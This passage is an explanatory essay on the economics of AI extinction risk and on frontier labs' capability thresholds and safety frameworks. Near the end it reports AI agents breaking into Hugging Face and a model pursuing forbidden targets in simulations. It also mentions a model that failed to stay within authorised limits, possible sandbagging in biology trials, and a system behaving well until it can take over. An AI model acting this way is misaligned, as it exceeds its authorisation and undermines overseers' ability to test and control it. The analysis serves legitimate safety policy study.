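which is the chance of survival times the wellbeing of the survivors. One more year of AI raises consumption by g × c. If u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption, the year's gain is g × c × u′(c). Its cost is a probability d of losing u(c). Society should continue while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when

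g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c)

Rearranging gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American, because a typical official value of a life, $10 million, comes to $250,000 for each of the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate, and d at 1 percent, a number he admits is made up. The ratio g/d is then 10, so society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, rather than six, as it is now.

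How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones values an extra unit at c^(−η), the same formula Weitzman used for climate change. If someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when η is 1 (log utility) and a quarter as much when η is 2.

With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c/c₀). This reaches 10 when consumption is e^4, or about 55, times c₀. At 10 percent annual growth, consumption takes 40 years to reach that level, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

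When η is 2, a year of life is worth 7(c/c₀) − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times its starting level. That takes 4.5 years, with a 96 percent chance of survival. When η is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2 percent risk.

### Why the results differ so much

When η is 2, wellbeing has a maximum. On Jones's scale the average American already has 6 out of a possible 7 points, so even unlimited wealth could improve her life by only a sixth. It makes little sense to risk those 6 points for part of the remaining one. Log utility has no maximum, which is why a one-in-three chance of extinction can seem worth accepting for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Jones finds it unappealing that, if AI offered infinite consumption immediately, a society with log utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

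Many economists use values of η between 1 and 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5 as a central estimate in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In Jones's model, that value would mean running the AI for about eight years, with an 8 percent chance of extinction. These estimates are based on ordinary choices about work, saving and risk, so it's doubtful that they apply to people 55 times richer than today's Americans.

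The result is just as sensitive to the danger. If d is 2 percent, g/d falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should never turn the AI on at any of these values of η. To be worth starting, the AI has to deliver growth of more than six times the yearly hazard. At the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of 1 percent a month, a single company would have to deliver growth of more than 72 percent a year. At the median estimate from the survey of AI researchers, roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, growth of about 0.3 percent would be enough. People therefore can't use the model to decide whether to start until they agree on the risk. Jones also suspects that an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to be dangerous.

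### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI could also cure diseases, and treats adopting AI as a single gamble for society. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| η | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate |
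|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

When η is 2 or 3, longer lives matter much more than unlimited wealth, because a person gains less from each extra dollar as they get richer, while a second century of life can be as good as the first. Extinction and ordinary death also both take away years of life, so a lower risk of one can directly make up for a higher risk of the other.

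Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a radical advance in medicine. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom as replying "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. A launch with a probability p of killing everyone increases their expected years of life if

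(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. That doesn't mean they should launch immediately, because waiting might make the launch safer. A year's delay costs the lives of those who die before the launch. If 1 percent of people die each year and p is 20 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers p by at least 0.8 percentage points. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research is making progress at that rate.

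Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) gives his summary as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause is attractive if researchers learn more from studying the finished system than from guessing about it. But it requires a company to stop when it is closest to the reward, and a system can be dangerous inside the laboratory before anyone deploys it.

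The 97 percent figure depends on counting only years of life. The same calculation would justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, which most people would consider monstrous. Jones's models also treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He notes that many people see these differently, and that the acceptable risk might be lower in a model that reflected their view.

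People care about more than their own lifespan. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader mentioned wanting their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he had set aside which timing would minimise the risk of extinction, so his answer covers only the interests of people already alive.

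### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models the adoption of a technology that might cause a disaster. People become more confident that it won't as time passes without one. If a disaster did happen, society couldn't fully withdraw the technology from the industries that already relied on it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that people should therefore adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, faster progress in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

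An invented example shows why it matters whether people can undo the damage. A technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and does 300 in harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it's dangerous. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20, on average. Waiting a year to find out whether it's safe loses a tenth of the benefit, but people then adopt the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72. If people could instead withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 10, adopting it immediately would be worth 78, which is better than waiting.

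Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible damage, so the argument for waiting seems strong, but it depends on people being able to learn about the danger without triggering it. They might learn little from years of using weak systems if the danger appears only in strong ones, or if a system behaves well until it can take over.

Even someone who accepts the argument has trouble calculating how long to wait. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error and hadn't found the best overall choice. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some of the cases.

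### What to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of economic output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people in his comparison and led Americans to give up about 4 percent of a year's output, though he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

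In the main version of the model, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values. The risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

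These results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the main estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

Eight percent of American output is more than $2 trillion a year, and it is hard to imagine AI safety researchers spending that much usefully. Jones allows for this by making each extra dollar less effective than the one before, but nobody knows how quickly the returns fall. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1 percent is easier to believe. He also takes the growth from AI as given, so his model leaves out the option of building less of it, which might be a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

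### Whether growth can make people safer

In Jones's first model, a society that turns off the AI faces no further danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting technological development is also dangerous if the world already contains technologies that could destroy it, such as nuclear weapons. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls, one will almost certainly happen eventually.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology makes people richer but also more able to destroy themselves. People can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying to detect pandemics early. A poor society gives up little because it badly needs the consumption. As it grows richer, it has less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so it gives up more of it for safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and falls later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner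 call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution.

The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1. So this society can reach safety through growth only under the same assumption that makes Jones's society turn off the AI early.

In one numerical example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and the current risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ten years ahead in technology skips the danger of those ten years and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A 1.1 percent chance that the jump itself causes a catastrophe would cancel that gain.

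Much of the danger from AI may come from jumps of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if the risk comes from developing new technology rather than living with it, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. A complete stop would then be safest. In a later abstract (2025), they say that when some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

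They mainly consider growth that speeds up all technologies equally, including vaccines and the tools for engineering a virus. Faster AI development may not speed them all up equally. Their strongest results also require governments to respond sensibly as the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling. This might happen if each country left safety to the others.

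The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it linked the danger to consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he also doubted that extra work on safety would be enough, or that real societies would behave as the model recommends. The 2024 version links the danger to technology, which resolves the first objection but not the others.

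### The number of systems

These models have a single hazard for the whole world, but companies may run millions of AI systems. If each of n systems independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a million systems and a one-in-a-million risk for each, the total risk is about 63 percent. A society that accepts a total risk of 1 percent a year could allow only about 10,000 of these systems. To keep the total for a million systems to one in a million, each would have to be about a million times safer, with a risk of one in a trillion.

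AI systems are unlikely to fail independently, since many are copies of one model or learned from similar data. Suppose each system's risk is still one in a million, but part of that risk comes from a shared flaw that makes either all the systems fail or none of them, and the rest is independent.

| Share of each system's risk from the common flaw | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe among a million systems |
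|---|---|
| None | 63 percent |
| Half | 39 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent |
| All | 1 in a million |

AI systems that share a flaw tend to fail together rather than in different years, which lowers the chance that any of them fails in a given year. This reduces the risk of catastrophe only if a single failure is enough to cause one. If a catastrophe requires at least a thousand systems to fail in the same year, a million independent systems will almost never cause one, but a million systems with the same flaw still could. Variety among systems therefore makes mass failure less likely but makes it more likely that at least one system fails.

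A cap on the number of systems therefore needs a definition of what counts as one. If a million copies of a model share the same dangerous tendency, they are closer to one system than to a million, and banning half of them would hardly reduce the risk. But if the danger comes from the different tasks and permissions people give each copy, the number of copies matters a great deal. A new company that builds its own model from scratch probably adds more independent risk than another customer using an existing one, and it may add little benefit if its model does much the same work as its competitors' models. Having fewer companies would reduce this added risk but concentrate power in the ones that remained.

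### The kind of system

A society can also choose AI that brings more benefit relative to its danger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre warns against combining autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (the breadth of what a system can do), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). People are effective because they have all three. A machine that matched or exceeded the best people in all three could replace people entirely, and Aguirre thinks a far superior one would be impossible to control.

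He wants governments to prevent the combination and encourage what he calls Tool AI. Such a system can be highly capable but narrow, like AlphaFold, or general but under constant human supervision. He believes these tools could transform medicine, science and education, and that people could govern the remaining risks.

Putting made-up numbers into Jones's first model shows what this could achieve. Suppose tools bring growth of 5 percent a year, half as much as the powerful AI, but the yearly risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. With η at 2, society should continue using the tools for about 40 years, compared with 4.5 years for the powerful AI. Consumption ends up at 7.3 times its starting level instead of 1.57 times, and the total risk is about 4 percent in both cases. The tools are a much better choice despite the slower growth. But if they brought growth of only 0.5 percent, they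 wouldn't be worth even their small risk.

To stop companies from building AI with the dangerous combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre proposes hard caps on computation. His example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP a second for running it. The first is 20 times the largest training run in the starting data of the GATE model. The second would limit one system to a fraction of a large modern data centre. Governments would write the caps into law, and chipmakers would build security features into AI chips to help enforce them. He considers enforcement feasible because only a handful of companies make these chips. Developers of systems with the dangerous combination would also be liable for any harm, even if they hadn't been careless, while builders of more limited systems would get legal protection.

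The main difficulty is that useful systems tend to acquire all three properties. An assistant that asks for approval at every step is slower than one that finishes the job on its own, and a tool that works in many fields can attract more customers than a tool that works in only one. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose their own actions will also learn and work better, so people will keep turning tools into agents. Aguirre accepts that the commercial pressure is strong. Companies hope to earn a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human work.

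He concludes that laws are needed to counter this pressure because the market won't counter it. The caps would help, but they don't measure autonomy. Once a company has trained a general model within the limits, a programmer can turn it into an agent without further training. Liability rules might discourage a programmer at a large company from doing this, but probably not an anonymous one. A tool can also be dangerous without having all three properties. A narrow program for designing proteins could help someone make a pathogen even if the program never acts on its own.

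### Unequal gains

Jones's calculations use an average American, but people with different incomes should want different amounts of AI. With η at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. If both could expect growth of 10 percent a year, the poorer person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent and the richer person less than 0.8 percent. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the poorer person should want to start the AI and the richer person should want to ban it.

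This assumes that both get the growth. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies, a worker whose consumption stays the same has no economic reason to accept any added risk, however poor she is. Average growth could be 10 percent while most people gained almost nothing. Society could tax the winners and share the proceeds, but a model based on average consumption assumes that this happens.

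The companies weigh the risk differently because they stand to gain much of the profit while everyone shares the danger. Jones notes that such effects on other people almost certainly make the market outcome inefficient, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. A company's willingness to risk its founders' lives is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

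### Future generations

Counting future people makes no difference in Jones's first model, because they all share equally in the gains and the danger. In the second model it makes a large difference, and the direction depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable chance of extinction falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the distant future, which is the usual argument for caution. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future much more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent.

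This happens because fewer people die each year while the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster forever. Almost all the value then lies in the huge population that exists only if the gamble succeeds. Jones shows that a simpler assumption gives a less extreme answer. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, a society that weighs all generations equally should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The decision about building AI this decade therefore depends on birth rates centuries from now, which is uncomfortable. A person who thinks we have no reason to create extra happy people would reject both calculations.

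### Inputs nobody has measured

Researchers can use data on how people behave to argue about η and the value of life, but they have no comparable data for the yearly danger from an AI that doesn't exist, or for the growth it would bring. The benefit of safety research is just as uncertain. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, yet Jones's estimate of what to spend and Bostrom's advice on when to pause both depend on that effect.

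A mistake about the danger does more harm the longer a society commits itself. Suppose it believes the risk is 1 percent a year when it is 5 percent. The plan to run the AI for 4.5 years then carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, and the plan to run it for 40 years carries an 86 percent chance. A society could limit the damage by committing to a single year and estimating the risk again before continuing. It would then face a risk of about 5 percent before the first review. The review would help only if somebody had learned something about the danger in the meantime and had the power to stop.

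## Setting capability thresholds

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, instead of how much harm is tolerable. People can test for such abilities, whereas nobody can test a model for a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. When a model reaches the threshold, its developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or stop. Catastrophe here means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, though the best-developed example of a threshold starts from a lesser harm, the money people lose to cybercrime.

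### From a harm to a test result

To derive a threshold, someone chooses a harm and how much of it they would tolerate. They list the steps an attacker must complete, estimate how much a model helps with each, and work out which test result corresponds to the tolerable amount of harm.

In an invented example, 1,000 criminal groups a year attempt a certain attack. It has four steps, and a group that reaches a step completes it half the time. A successful attack costs the victim $50 million. The chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent, so the attacks do about $3.1 billion of damage a year. If society will tolerate another $1 billion of damage a year from AI, it can allow 20 more successful attacks a year, which would raise the success rate to 8.25 percent.

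If the model helps with only one step, the success rate at that step can rise from 50 to 66 percent before the damage exceeds the limit. The developer can then test how often people complete the step with the model's help, and add safeguards if more than 66 percent succeed. If the model helps equally with all four steps, the threshold for each step falls to just under 54 percent, because the gains multiply across the steps.

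Few published thresholds come from a calculation like this. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that the companies' cyber thresholds typically lack a specific model of the attack and are only weakly linked to evidence. The researchers want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when an AI model is getting close to one.

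### A worked case in cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted the whole derivation. They wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check, because a company with strict rules comes under pressure when its competitors have weaker ones. They calculate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

N × P × h

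where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average loss when it does.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide the total among ten kinds of attack. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, which use deceptive messages to steal passwords. If 10 percent succeed and each success costs $10,000, phishing costs $80 billion. They also assume 50,000 attempts to take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. If half succeed at $4 million each, these attacks cost $100 billion.

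They then add a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume it would lead to 20 percent more phishing attempts, of which 12 percent would succeed, for an extra $19.2 billion. It would also lead to 10 percent more attempts at network takeovers, of which 60 percent would succeed, for an extra $12 billion. The ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through Anthropic's servers.

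The added harm depends heavily on who has access. The columns below show how it changes with the estimated cost of cybercrime without AI.

| Who can use the model | $100 billion a year | $500 billion a year | $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, because the company has published the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
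| Anyone, through servers with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues borrow their tolerable level, $1 billion, from a Californian law on catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law concerns a single incident and most of their total comes from many small crimes. To get the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have through an open service. They don't claim that any company's vetting works this well, and the reductions in the table are their own guesses.

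The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing make up 73 percent of the total, and defenders probably already use AI most effectively against those. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that added harm, about $18 billion would remain. But the calculation covers only additional attempts. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 10, they would add $16 billion.

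Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as their test. A model reaches their lowest threshold if it can complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model did this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in six.

They chose "more than zero" because any other line, such as 5 percent, would need its own justification. To stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But one success in ten runs would still meet that requirement, because its 95 percent interval starts at 0.25 percent. Requiring the interval to start above 1 percent would work better, since that would take two successes in ten.

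A larger problem is that the test has little to do with the calculation. By the same arithmetic, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, because it helps with phishing and other simple crimes. A threshold derived from a $1 billion limit would therefore have to be far lower than the one Anterola and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures and rests on the change from no completed attacks to some. That change is a sensible point at which to demand more scrutiny of a model, but even in the area with the best data, the threshold isn't derived from a tolerable level of harm.

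### Why the biology threshold has no number

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set their lower thresholds for biological weapons at roughly the point where a model gives serious help to people with limited training or resources. Anterola and colleagues still couldn't quantify this threshold. They can check estimates about cybercrime against records of real break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen. The number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are therefore all expert guesses, with almost no past attacks to check them against.

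The steps also differ in what they require, since a biological attacker needs information at first and materials and practical skill later. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, help with an easy step raises the overall chance much less than help with a hard one. If attackers already get the planning right half the time, perfect advice can at most double that chance. Raising their success rate at a laboratory step from 1 to 10 percent would multiply the overall chance by ten.

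So far models have helped most by providing information. The best models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts score about 22 percent. However, a 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without the models of the time. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be due to chance. A model might also have held back if it recognised that it was in a trial.

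The practical obstacles may not last, because robots and specialised design programs are taking over some of the skilled work. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose that a threshold should eventually apply when a model raises the chance of a complete attack by a factor fixed in advance, such as two, by helping with the practical steps. A panel of experts would have to estimate this increase, and nobody has yet published an estimate that covers every step.

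In the meantime, companies have erred on the side of caution. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it said it had no definitive evidence.

### Measuring whether AI research has sped up

The worry about automated AI research is that AI progress could become too fast for people to control. Because there is no attack to model, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold on the speed of progress.

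Anterola and colleagues found that the companies' rules are more similar than they look. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's threshold is reached after (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress, and Anthropic's after (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit either. Anterola and colleagues propose five times the usual speed for at least three months as a common minimum. They would measure speed by a score that combines many tests of AI ability.

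On Anthropic's version of this score, Mythos Preview got 161, 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well short of five times.

But if Anthropic kept up that pace, it would gain a year of extra progress in just over seven months. By the end of a year it would have passed the speed in its own threshold without triggering the common one. A threshold based on total extra progress, instead of a particular speed, would close this gap.

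The rule also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have just bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is a concern whatever the cause, because it leaves people less time to prepare for each new ability. They also point out that the score measures how quickly a company built its latest model, before that model could help build the next one.

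### What the companies' frameworks require

The table summarises the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does the same to many of the best-defended systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on them from a general goal | None | Gives enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
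| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts develop dangerous new ones, or does all the technical work itself | Lower: helps people with basic technical training. Upper: helps expert teams cause far more damage than Covid-19 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Five times the 2024 speed for several months | Double the normal speed over a year | Speeds up progress substantially |

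Crossing a threshold rarely means a company has to stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI staff assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer should make a compelling argument that its model doesn't significantly raise the chance of small groups causing a catastrophe. Earlier versions specified in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, but the current version leaves this to the report that accompanies each model. Google DeepMind links its capability threshold for AI research to a specific level of model security.

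Some companies promise to halt development in certain circumstances. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of surprising test results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning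 and actions wherever it ran as an agent.

OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

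OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. At first, only a small group of testers could use those abilities, and more defenders were due to get access later.

OpenAI releases such a model to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. But the restrictions block some of that work, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The new monitoring also adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

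OpenAI followed its framework, which lets it release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". When the framework came out in 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework mostly didn't say how sure the company had to be that its safeguards would work, and so wasn't much of a commitment.

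Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but at a 91.5 percent refusal rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including filters and monitoring, and the combined failure rate may be much lower, but its framework doesn't set a maximum for that rate.

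The timing also raises doubts about where OpenAI set the threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before any model had officially reached the Critical level, and Astra wasn't involved. In a later simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra never did so in the same simulation. The more capable model apparently behaved better, so ranking the two by capability alone would have misjudged which was more dangerous in that situation.

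OpenAI's next decision had more to do with the model's behaviour than its ability. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The decision can be read as evidence that a company will give up a product for safety. It is also evidence of how much depends on the company's discretion, because no capability threshold separated GPT-6.1 from the model OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier.

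### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe, but the policy it adopted on 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's policy calls safety "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. A pause by one company might therefore achieve little. But every company can reason this way, as with the argument for matching competitors' weaker safeguards. If three companies are level and each will pause only when it has a clear lead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer to.

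OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, so the headline of the newsletter Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved too sweeping. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, and a promise to pause is supposed to work before anything goes wrong.

The new policy also dropped cyberattacks as a category. Earlier versions had described a cyber threshold but said its exact level wasn't yet clear. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack three times as often as GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5, though weaker, triggered OpenAI's rules and led to new safeguards and a restricted-access programme, while Mythos triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may still have taken precautions with Mythos, but this policy didn't require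 any.

### How thresholds fail

A threshold is useful only if somebody notices in time that a model is approaching it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at the simulated network attack, and two months later Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten. Part of that jump occurs because small improvements at each step compound over a long task. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 percent of the time will complete all of them in about 3 percent of runs, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will do so in 52 percent.

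Partial scores gave more warning. The average number of steps completed rose from 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. Developers can therefore avoid some surprises by tracking these scores and adding safeguards well before a model can do the whole task. Tracking partial success helps only with dangers that somebody has already broken down into steps.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In the simulated network attack, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who uses more tokens than the testers did may get more out of the model. Small samples can also mislead, because a model that completes an attack 5 percent of the time will fail ten runs in a row 60 percent of the time and appear to be below the threshold. Many companies say they will try to test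 their models at full strength. They can also get some protection against weak tests by treating a threshold as crossed whenever they can't rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Vague wording causes trouble even when the tests are good. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It added that the upper threshold, read literally, described help that "many models already" provide. Anthropic decided that the literal reading didn't match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can set aside its plain meaning.

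Thresholds can be worded more precisely. One from the AI company Magic describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computation. A model crosses the threshold if this attacker, using it, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. But "substantial" could mean many things, and nobody can safely run the experiment on a real power grid.

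Companies also revise their own thresholds, sometimes just as their models approach them. OpenAI's Critical level for persuasion covered models able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The company removed the persuasion category in 2025 because it thought persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this justified the removal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

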